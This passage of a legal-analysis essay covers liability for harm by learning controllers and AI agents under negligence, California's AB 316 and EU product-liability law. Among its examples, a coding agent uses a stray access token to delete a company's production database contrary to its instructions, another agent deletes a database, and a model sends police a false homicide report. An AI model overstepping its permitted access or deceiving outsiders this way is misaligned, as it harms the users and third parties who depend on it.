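Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out a more general method in a 2005 paper on causes and explanations. The method describes a situation using variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. For the lift, let R be 1 if the reward ignores long waits, S be 1 if the sensor is stuck, and H be 1 if the patient is stranded. The equation is H = max(R, S), and in fact all three variables are 1.

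Roughly speaking, an event is a cause of an outcome under their definition if three conditions hold:

- Both the event and the outcome actually happened.
- There is some way of setting the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. Further restrictions ensure that this imagined setting does not create a causal link that was absent in reality.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

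To test the reward, imagine that the sensor worked:

$$H(R=1,\, S=0) = 1, \qquad H(R=0,\, S=0) = 0$$

If the sensor works, the reward determines whether the patient is stranded, so the reward counts as a cause. The sensor counts as one by the same reasoning. Under the later version of the definition that Halpern published in 2015, the two faults together are the cause and each is part of it.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much each cause contributed. If k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on a given cause, the degree of responsibility of that cause is

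$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

A fault that passes the but-for test needs no changes and scores 1. In the lift example, the sensor must be repaired before the reward matters. That is one change, so k is 1 and the reward scores one half, as does the stuck sensor. If it took fourteen people to move the bus, six of the other nineteen would have to stop before any one push became decisive, so each person would score one seventh.

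These scores are not shares of a total (the twenty scores for the bus add up to nearly three), so a court could not simply use them to divide damages. They also depend on how the faults combined. If the sensor's fault had stopped the call from reaching the controller, the reward would have had no effect. In a model that represents this intermediate step, the sensor scores 1 and the reward scores 0, although the same two things were wrong and the patient waited just as long. An investigator would need the recorded observation to know which model was correct.

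The scores apply to the reward and the sensor, not to a person. Chockler and Halpern partly fill this gap with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting. Leaving the sensor aside, if the developer believed there was a one-in-twenty chance that the reward would strand anyone, the developer's degree of blame is 0.05. If the developer had done the arithmetic and seen that long waits were almost certain, it would have been close to 1. Chockler and Halpern recognise that what a person should have known may also matter, which would prevent the developer from escaping blame by avoiding the arithmetic.

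### Causes in a long run of decisions

A run of 54 decisions is harder to analyse, because each decision changes the situation in which the controller makes the next. Suppose a lift needs 45 seconds to reach floor 34, and the controller reconsiders every 33 seconds. Two decisions in a row would have to change to bring the lift, because if only one changed, the controller would call the lift back before it arrived. For a typical decision, k is therefore 1 and the score is one half. The reward would score 1 if replacing it would have changed enough of the decisions to bring a lift. This agrees with the earlier point that the patient's lawyers should look at the design rather than at any one dispatch.

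Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic extended the structural approach to sequential decisions in a 2022 paper on actual causality and responsibility attribution. They studied several agents that act together, each seeing only part of the situation, so their work applies only indirectly to a single controller. They showed how to translate such a problem into a structural model, with the agents' actions among its variables. They found that some well-known definitions of causation gave counter-intuitive causes, and proposed one that takes more account of how one agent's action depends on another's. They also argued that a fair responsibility score should take into account how many causes an agent took part in and whether the agent could manipulate its own score.

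The calculation quickly becomes very large. Even with only two options at each of the 54 decisions, the controller would have about 18 million billion possible sequences of actions. In 2023, Triantafyllou and Radanovic proposed a search method that approximates the scores using a fixed amount of computation. Both papers rely on a model of what would have happened after each alternative action, so the outcome of a dispute about a real building would probably depend on the simulator.

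### Blame, causation and liability

Causal contribution, moral responsibility and legal liability are distinct, and one can be present without the others. Matthias says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look wider than it is.

| Person | Contributed causally? | Morally to blame? | Legally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers in the lobby, whose calls drew the lifts away | yes | no | no |
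| A careful manufacturer whose lift was nonetheless defective | yes | no | possibly, to the patient, under strict liability |
| An owner who ignored complaints, so that the executive missed a meeting | yes | yes | probably not, unless a contract covers the loss |
| The owner's insurer | no | no | only to pay what the policy covers |

The case of the careful manufacturer matters most for the argument about gaps. Even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for the wait, a legislature can still make the manufacturer pay, because it profits from the lifts and can spread the cost over all its customers. This strict liability does not imply that the manufacturer did anything wrong. It also differs from Kiener's answerability, because a person who is answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, which generally makes no difference under strict liability.

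Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against stopping at compensation. A company that can easily afford to pay may change nothing, and the patient may be paid without learning why the lift never came. Their objection concerns what liability leaves undone, so it gives the patient no reason to delay a claim until philosophers agree about blame.

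## Negligence by those who build, deploy or use the agent

A negligence claim suits the patient on floor 34 because it does not require anyone to have chosen the half-hour wait. To succeed, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused damage of a foreseeable kind.

### Developer, deployer and user

In the tower, the developer is the lift manufacturer and the deployer is the owner. The user might be an events manager who switches on a mode that favours the lobby while conference guests arrive.

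The manufacturer probably owes the patient a duty of care, because it knows that people will depend on its product for one narrow job. Whether it breached that duty depends mostly on what it did before release. A manufacturer that rewarded the agent for a low mean wait without working out what behaviour this allowed would have a weak defence. One that had simulated conferences, tested the longest waits and added an alarm may have taken reasonable care, even if somebody was still stranded.

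As occupier of the building, the owner must take reasonable care under England's Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 to see that visitors are reasonably safe in using the premises. An owner can't be expected to inspect a neural network, and a court may accept that it was reasonable to rely on a competent manufacturer. But the owner hears the complaints from floor 34 and decides whether the caretaker is trained to take manual control of a lift in an emergency.

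The events manager knows least about the controller. She would probably be in breach if the instructions warned that the mode she used could leave the upper floors unserved and she still left it on all morning. Without such a warning, she was only using a feature as intended.

To win a negligence claim against the agent's builder, deployer or user, the patient has to prove that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a prompt lift would have given the patient a 60 percent chance of avoiding the injury, English law treats the delay as the cause and awards full damages, but if the chance was 40 percent, the patient gets nothing.

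### Why the executive usually loses

English courts restrict claims for purely financial loss mainly because such losses spread much further than injuries, which are confined to the people injured. If an executive is stranded, for example, the employer may lose a contract, a supplier may then lose an order, and so on.

In Spartan Steel v Martin, a case from the early 1970s, contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had to stop melting metal. The factory recovered the value of the metal damaged in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for four further melts that the power cut prevented, although the same carelessness caused both losses. In the same way, the patient can claim lost earnings because they follow from an injury, but the executive cannot claim for a loss that follows only from a delay.

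In 2019, the California Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a large gas leak drove residents away.

A Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had the kind of special relationship with a passenger that the executive lacks. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told the passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. His loss was purely financial, but he was a customer who had reasonably relied on information from the airline's website. The executive's firm may have a better claim under its lease, if the lease promises a working lift service.

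### The kind of harm, not the exact act

Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular wait. A court would generally ask only whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of this kind.

In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp to the hole and the lamp fell in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his negligence claim because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

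It is therefore enough that the manufacturer could foresee that such a controller might leave someone waiting a very long time, and that a person waiting high in a tower might urgently need to get down or have help come up. The manufacturer does not need to have foreseen that a conference would teach the controller to neglect one floor. If it knew roughly how bad the results could be, it has a weak defence in saying that it could not know what the controller would learn.

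However, much depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of harm. In Doughty v Turner, decided the year after Hughes, a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. Shortly afterwards, an unexpected chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different in kind from a splash, which would have been foreseeable, so the worker lost.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite with approval the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. This seems right about individual errors, but a developer can measure how often a lift controller leaves people waiting without being able to explain any one wait. The argument is stronger for general-purpose agents, which can fail in more ways than anyone can list.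 In July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. A claimant might call this "an agent with internet access misleading an outsider", which sounds foreseeable, while Anthropic's lawyers would presumably describe it more narrowly to make it sound less so.

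### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a risk does not oblige anyone to remove it at any cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known way of weighing the two in United States v Carroll Towing (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. He suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

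Suppose the tower's controller strands somebody 20 times a year, and each stranding has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of £100,000. The expected loss per year is

$$20 \times 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

An alarm and someone to answer it would cost £5,000 a year. If the alarm prevented every stranding, leaving it out would clearly be negligent under Hand's test. It would still be worth having if it prevented just over a quarter of them.

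The calculation requires only a rate, so it still applies when an agent is unpredictable in every single case and nobody can say which passenger will be stranded, or when. The rate may be hard to notice, though. With these figures, about 82 percent of years would pass without any loss, and after three such years an owner could easily conclude that the alarm was a waste of money.

Hand's test can also excuse a defendant. If the alarm prevents 80 percent of strandings, four remain, with an expected loss of £4,000 a year. The defendant would not then have to add a second safeguard costing another £5,000. Somebody would still suffer the £100,000 loss once in 25 years on average. Because everyone had taken reasonable care, that person would have no claim in negligence and could recover only if the law imposed liability without fault.

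English judges weigh the same factors but rarely do the arithmetic. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. A defendant can't rely on not having data that it should have collected. If the manufacturer never measured long waits, a court can ask what the manufacturer would have found by measuring them.

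### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

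According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token (in effect a password for software) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system deleted the storage volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the ordinary backups with the volume, so they were deleted too.

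The most recent backup PocketOS could find at the time was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway later recovered all the data, which partly undid the damage Crane had described. Contrary to Crane's account, Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process did not make this choice obvious. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such period when a program sent the same command. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48 hours for programs.

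When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its instructions. Like any language model's account of itself, this reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The command and the token are better evidence, and neither side disputes them.

### Who might be liable to whom

| Party | What it could have done | Main obstacle to a claim against it |
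|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | trained and tested the model more thoroughly against deletions nobody had requested | other companies chose the agent's tools and permissions |
| Cursor, developer of the agent software | made the software block destructive commands, as well as forbidding them in written instructions | its contract, and how PocketOS had set up the agent |
| PocketOS, deployer and user | kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup elsewhere | it did not know what the token allowed |
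| Railway, host of the database | given programs the same 48 hours as people | it obeyed a valid command from a customer's own account |

The case against Railway looks fairly strong on breach. It already had the safeguard in one part of its product and extended it to the other within about a week, so the burden of adding it can't have been prohibitive. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But the dashboard's 48-hour safeguard existed before the accident, so that rule would not exclude evidence of it.

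Cursor's liability depends on facts that the published accounts do not establish. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production system, but he does not say whether PocketOS had set the agent to ask for approval before running commands. He sensibly concludes that a model may not follow an instruction in a prompt, so something else has to enforce it. This also applies to PocketOS, which relied on such instructions too.

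Causation is simpler here than in the example of the stuck sensor and the faulty reward, where either fault alone would have caused the harm. This loss would not have happened without all of the faults. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and so would an approval step if somebody had refused the command. An undo period or a separate backup would have made the deletion only a nuisance. Each omission therefore passes the but-for test, and a court would have to divide responsibility among the parties. It would probably reduce PocketOS's own damages for its share of the fault.

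Damage is harder to establish, because the rental firms lost time and trade, which are financial losses, and the law is unsettled on whether deleting data counts as damage to property. The firms' best claims are probably under their contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS's best claims are probably under its contracts with Cursor and Railway. A customer who arrived to find no car would be in much the same position as the executive.

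### When earlier incidents count as a warning

A court judges a defendant by what a careful person would have known at the time. In 1947, a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients in an English hospital after a contaminant seeped in through invisible cracks in its glass container. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the staff had not been negligent because nobody knew of the danger in 1947, though the same practice would have been negligent by 1954.

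Published incidents can also help show that harm by an agent was foreseeable. The Indian Express reports that more frequent break-ins by agents could make it easier to argue that later ones were foreseeable. This should hold only for similar risks, since a lift manufacturer can learn very little about the risks of its own product from a break-in during a cybersecurity test.

Railway had a much closer warning. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, apparently posted around March 2026, a customer using the name johanstivenrengifo told the company that an AI agent asked to look into a connection error had deleted a database and its storage. One complaint on a support forum may not reach the people who design the product, but Railway could hardly call the next deletion unimaginable. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the PocketOS deletion by saying the company had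 tests for this. If so, Railway had foreseen the risk, and the remaining question is whether it did enough to prevent it.

A company's own warnings may also count against it. In its stock market filing of 26 October, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic said that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, so such a general statement would not show that Anthropic foresaw a particular kind of harm. But it would make it awkward to argue that harmful independent action was unforeseeable. The filing can't show what Anthropic knew six months earlier, in April.

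### California's AB 316

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from 1 January 2026. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, the section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used that AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It would include the tower's controller and a coding agent, but arguably not the hand-written lift formula, which follows fixed rules.

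In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the law bars. It gave Air Canada as an example of an attempt. The airline had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might prevent a defendant from presenting any evidence about how the AI behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this point. Under the final text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

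These exceptions leave defendants a good deal of room, and the claimant still has to prove every step of a negligence claim. The lift manufacturer can't escape responsibility by arguing that the controller acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the wait. Both arguments would rest on largely the same evidence, that the controller learned something nobody expected. Courts will have to separate them, and a reasonable test would be whether the evidence concerns what a careful developer could have known and done, or only how independent the machine was. In the PocketOS case, Cursor could not blame Claude's autonomy, but it could point to the token that PocketOS left in a file and to Railway's lack of an undo function.

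### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar view of the autonomy argument. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with desires of their own. He compared them to tools that do what somebody tells them, and said reviews of audit trails had shown agents carrying out instructions.

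This is sound as a warning against blaming the machine, but an "instruction" can be to pursue a goal or to take a particular action. PocketOS gave its agent a task in staging, and on Crane's account nobody told it to delete anything. The tower's owner asks for short waits, not for anyone to be stranded. Ferguson seems to accept part of this. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he also said that new questions arise when a tool behaves unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for the result.

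*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts these remarks with Ferguson's position two years earlier, when he opposed penalising Rytr for making an AI writing tool that customers could use to write fake reviews. The two positions may be compatible, since a dishonest customer would have written the fake reviews, whereas in the recent incidents there may be no wrongdoer outside the company.

The FTC disclosed an inquiry into the industry on 30 September, after a series of incidents that included the many-agent attack on Hugging Face. Infobae reports that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November it had announced no action against either company. Ferguson's statements do not bind a court in a negligence claim, and an FTC case would concern unfair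 or deceptive business practices. But the documents the FTC has requested, on incidents and safeguards, are the kind that would show what a developer knew.

### Contracts that move the loss

A contract can leave most of a loss with the party less at fault. Suppose a court awards the patient £100,000 and finds the manufacturer 70 percent responsible and the owner 30 percent. In England, the patient can usually collect the whole sum from either. If the owner pays in full, it would normally recover £70,000 from the manufacturer. But if their contract caps such payments at £20,000, the owner bears the remaining £80,000.

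The cap does not reduce what the patient receives, because the patient never agreed to it. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, even a contract with the patient could not have excluded liability for an injury caused by negligence. For other losses, the Act generally lets a business rely on such a term in its standard conditions only if the term is reasonable.

Developers of agents cap their liability too. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic warned investors that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. Anthropic gave deleting data and making financial transactions as examples of acts that may be hard to reverse. A small company that deploys an agent is unlikely to negotiate a higher cap, so it should assume it will bear much of the loss itself and limit the agent's permissions accordingly.

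### Users in regulated businesses

Some users also have duties to a regulator, which they can't pass on by contract. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, examined online platforms, data protection, financial services and the EU's AI Act. They found that responsibility stays mainly with the business that uses the AI, although its suppliers have much of the knowledge and control. A bank may not know how a model tends to fail, and the developer does not know what the bank will use it for. The bank could ask in its contract for information about how the model fails, but suppliers often treat this as confidential, and the bank may not know what to ask.

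The duty can be stricter than reasonable care. Data protection law requires an organisation to achieve certain results, and regulators have refused to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse. When a scoring system used by the Dutch tax authority flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator held it responsible for deploying the system and using its output. Reed and colleagues argue that, in practice, guidance and enforcement policies soften such duties to something between reasonable care and a guarantee.

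They want regulators to recognise suppliers' role but keep the user primarily responsible. They also point out that a business that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, whereas one that hardly monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance. Negligence law partly removes that advantage because a court also considers what the defendant should have known, so the tower's owner would gain little by leaving the complaints from floor 34 unread.

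## Product liability when the product keeps changing

Even if a negligence claim failed because everybody took reasonable care, the patient on floor 34 might still win a strict liability claim for a defective product. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law covers.

Under the rules that European countries adopted from 1985, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product left its hands. If a bottle explodes in a kitchen, for example, the manufacturer may be able to show that a shopkeeper cracked it. This defence is hard to apply to a controller that learns in use. Suppose the tower's controller served every floor properly when new, then learned over three months to neglect floor 34. The manufacturer would say the defect was the learned policy, which did not exist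 at the time of sale. The patient would say the defect was in the original design, which let the controller learn such a policy. Both descriptions are accurate, so the law has to specify which one counts.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 rules, mostly favors the patient.

### Product, defect and damage

Under the Directive, a product is any movable item, including one built into a building. Software now counts too, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, so the tower's lifts and their controller are both products. A developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

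Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Directive's articles, adds that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Article 5 gives compensation only for damage from a defective product, so the patient must still show that the controller was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even though the recital taken alone would make the manufacturer liable for any harm a learning product caused.

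This could be the hardest part of the claim. The test concerns safety rather than quality, so a lift is not defective just because it is slow. The manufacturer could argue that nobody regards an ordinary passenger lift as rescue equipment. The patient could answer that a sick person can't walk down 34 floors, so a controller that may ignore a call for half an hour is unsafe. The patient's argument seems better, but no court has decided the point for a learning controller. A warning in the manual that the controller might behave unexpectedly would not be enough to make a defective controller safe.

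The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally, so PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its deleted database. The executive has no claim under it either, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

### Getting the evidence and proving the case

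The manufacturer holds most of the records that would explain the wait. Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

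Disclosure can require the manufacturer to compile documents from information it already holds, such as a table of the longest waits on each floor. It is less clear whether a court could order a replay of the 9:14 dispatch, since a replay produces new evidence.

Article 10 adds several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The safety rule presumption covers a product that lacks legally required logging, so a breach of Article 12 of the AI Act would help the patient prove a defect if that article applied to the controller. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding bottle. Half an hour without a lift may seem an equally obvious malfunction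 to the patient, but the manufacturer would point out that the lifts were running all morning.

Another presumption was clearly written with machine learning in mind. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient needs to show only that the defect or link is likely, and does not have to explain how the controller works. This may help a good deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, but it may change little in Ireland, where a claimant already has to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

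### Which products and which countries

The Directive covers products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both sets of rules will apply in parallel for about ten years.

Each member state had to pass a law by the same date. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, while ten others, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, had published drafts. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its Act on 27 October. At about that time, DLA Piper described Spain as at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*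 (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government had said it would meet the deadline.

These delays matter because one private party generally cannot sue another under a directive until a national law implements it. A patient in a country that is late would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret to fit the Directive as far as they can, or try to sue the state for its delay.

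Germany also went further than the Directive by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted, at a hearing in April, that a national parliament had the power to do this. The Directive's recitals suggest that a parliament does have this power, since they list disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate. If a third party refuses to disclose, the court does not presume a defect.

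### From the sale to the injury

Suppose the tower is in Frankfurt and its controller learns in use. The manufacturer can send it updates over the internet.

| Date | Event | Who would be liable for an injury at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | the lifts go into service | the manufacturer, if the design is already unsafe |
| 30 April 2027 | the controller has learned to neglect floor 34 | the manufacturer |
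| 1 June 2027 | the owner removes the reward's penalty for long waits | the manufacturer if it authorised the change; otherwise probably the owner, and possibly both |
| 14 September 2027 | the patient waits half an hour and suffers a lasting injury | the same parties as on 1 June |

On 30 April, the manufacturer might argue that the defect appeared after the sale. Article 11 still allows this defence, except where the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so most connected products will remain under the manufacturer's control. In the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government similarly justified the change by arguing that manufacturers who keep control can still prevent defects after the product leaves the factory.

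If the manufacturer had cut its connection to the lifts in February, it could in principle use the defence. The patient could then argue that the unsafe design existed from the start, and the recital on unexpected behaviour supports that argument.

The owner's change on 1 June is harder to classify. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. If the product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Removing the penalty for long waits could well meet both conditions.

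If the manufacturer supplied a settings page for adjusting the reward, it probably authorised the change, and an authorised change stays within its control. If the owner hired a programmer to get round a lock, the owner is the more natural defendant. But the manufacturer could still send updates, and the definition, read literally, makes that ability enough to keep the product within the manufacturer's control. The patient's lawyers would so sue both. Where both are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and an outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

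Some commentators expect deployers to become manufacturers quite easily. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* says that reconfiguring a product can have this effect, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could too. That seems right for an owner who deliberately retrains the controller, but an owner whose tenants merely press buttons should not count as a manufacturer, because the original manufacturer designed the controller to learn from those presses.

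Learning can be a substantial modification. The Directive's recitals then treat the changed product as newly put into service at the time of the change, which affects how long people can sue. An injured person normally has to sue within three years of learning the essential facts, and within ten years of the product going into service, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. For lifts that go into service in February 2027, the ten years end in February 2037. If the controller strands somebody in 2040, that person would have to show that the controller had changed substantially in the meantime, in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. A manufacturer that listed many possible changes in 2027 would be safer from late claims, although the list would also show what the manufacturer knew.

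### Frozen controllers and controllers with memory

The result is different if the controller does not update its policy in use.

| Date | Frozen controller | Controller with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | manufacturer, if the policy is unsafe | manufacturer, if the policy or the way it uses its notes is unsafe |
| 30 April 2027 | manufacturer, on the same basis, because the policy is the same | manufacturer, though it may blame the stored notes |
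| 1 June 2027 | a change of reward has no effect until somebody retrains the controller | the same, but the owner could change its behaviour at once by adding a note |
| 14 September 2027 | manufacturer, unless the owner had it retrained without authority | manufacturer, and possibly the owner if its note caused the wait |

If a controller is frozen, it is fairly easy to determine whether a defect existed at the time of sale. An expert can load the original version, give it the observations from September and see whether it neglects floor 34. If it does, it would have done the same in February given the same observations. The manufacturer could still argue that the owner was using the lifts in a way nobody could reasonably foresee, but that argument would be weak for conferences in an office tower. If the manufacturer had replaced the controller with a better version in August, that alone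 would not prove that the earlier one was defective.

Information is not a product under the Directive, so the manufacturer might argue that its software was sound and that only the notes in the agent's memory were wrong. This argument is weak, because the software determined what to write down and how to use it. The manufacturer has a better case if the owner wrote "keep all lifts in the lobby", unless a careful design would have ignored such a note when somebody had been waiting for twenty minutes.

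### Alternative designs in American law

American product liability is mainly state law, and states use different tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. In Barker v Lull Engineering (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either test. If a California claimant using the risk-utility test shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

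In Soule v General Motors (1994), the same court later limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. The patient might still be able to use the test, since most people know roughly how long a lift should take, even if they don't understand neural networks.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, proposed a stricter rule in 1998 that many states follow in some form. Under this rule, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using it made the product not reasonably safe. European claimants don't have to propose an alternative design, though one would be useful evidence.

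Nobody designed the individual parameters of a learned policy, and no expert could write a better set by hand. The alternative design therefore has to be something people choose.

A different reward is the obvious candidate. In a direct calculation, a penalty on squared waits favours Policy A over Policy B, which strands ten people, but a controller trained with that penalty may not learn Policy A. The patient's expert would have to train new controllers with the squared penalty, preferably several, because training runs that use different random numbers can produce different policies. The expert would also need the manufacturer's simulator and training data.

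A constraint is easier to prove. The expert could add a rule to the existing controller that no call may wait longer than 300 seconds, and check in a simulation whether a lift would have reached the patient by 9:05. The rule's main drawback is a longer average wait, an increase of 2.2 seconds in the comparison of Policies A and B. The manufacturer's best answer would be that no controller could keep the rule on a very busy morning.

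The patient could also propose a controller that stops learning on release. The expert would run the version from 1 February on the recorded button presses and compare its longest waits with the real ones. The manufacturer would say that the owner paid for a controller that could adapt to conferences. If learning in use saves each of 1,000 passengers 2 seconds in a morning, together they save about 33 minutes, roughly as long as the patient waited. In a less drastic alternative, a copy of the controller would learn from the recorded data, and the manufacturer would release each new version only after testing it for long waits. This would keep much of the benefit of learning, so it may be the hardest alternative for a manufacturer to reject.

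American rules on defective design also concern the product as it was at the time of sale, so a claimant would have to argue that the risk of bad learning was part of the original design. Courts have disagreed about whether software alone counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character Technologies chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

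### The Law Commission's proposals

The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force. It applies in Northern Ireland, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*. A patient in Belfast could therefore have rights that a patient in London lacks.

On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms of the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. Parliament would then have to pass any change.

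The Commission provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products no matter how a company supplies them. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) explains that a producer that made or authorised certain modifications, or failed to supply updates, could no longer argue that the defect did not exist at the time of sale. Courts would also consider whether a product can keep learning. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) reports that they would consider how far the producer could have used its continuing control to reduce a risk, and whether it did so. This would help a patient if the manufacturer could see the long waits on floor 34 but sent no update.

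The Commission also lists seven principles, any one of which would be enough to show a defect. One resembles the American test of a reasonable alternative design, and applies if the producer could reasonably have removed or materially reduced the risk "without compromising the product's benefits". A cap on long waits fails a strict reading of this condition, because it slightly lengthens the average wait. A court would probably ignore so small a loss, but larger losses will cause disputes.

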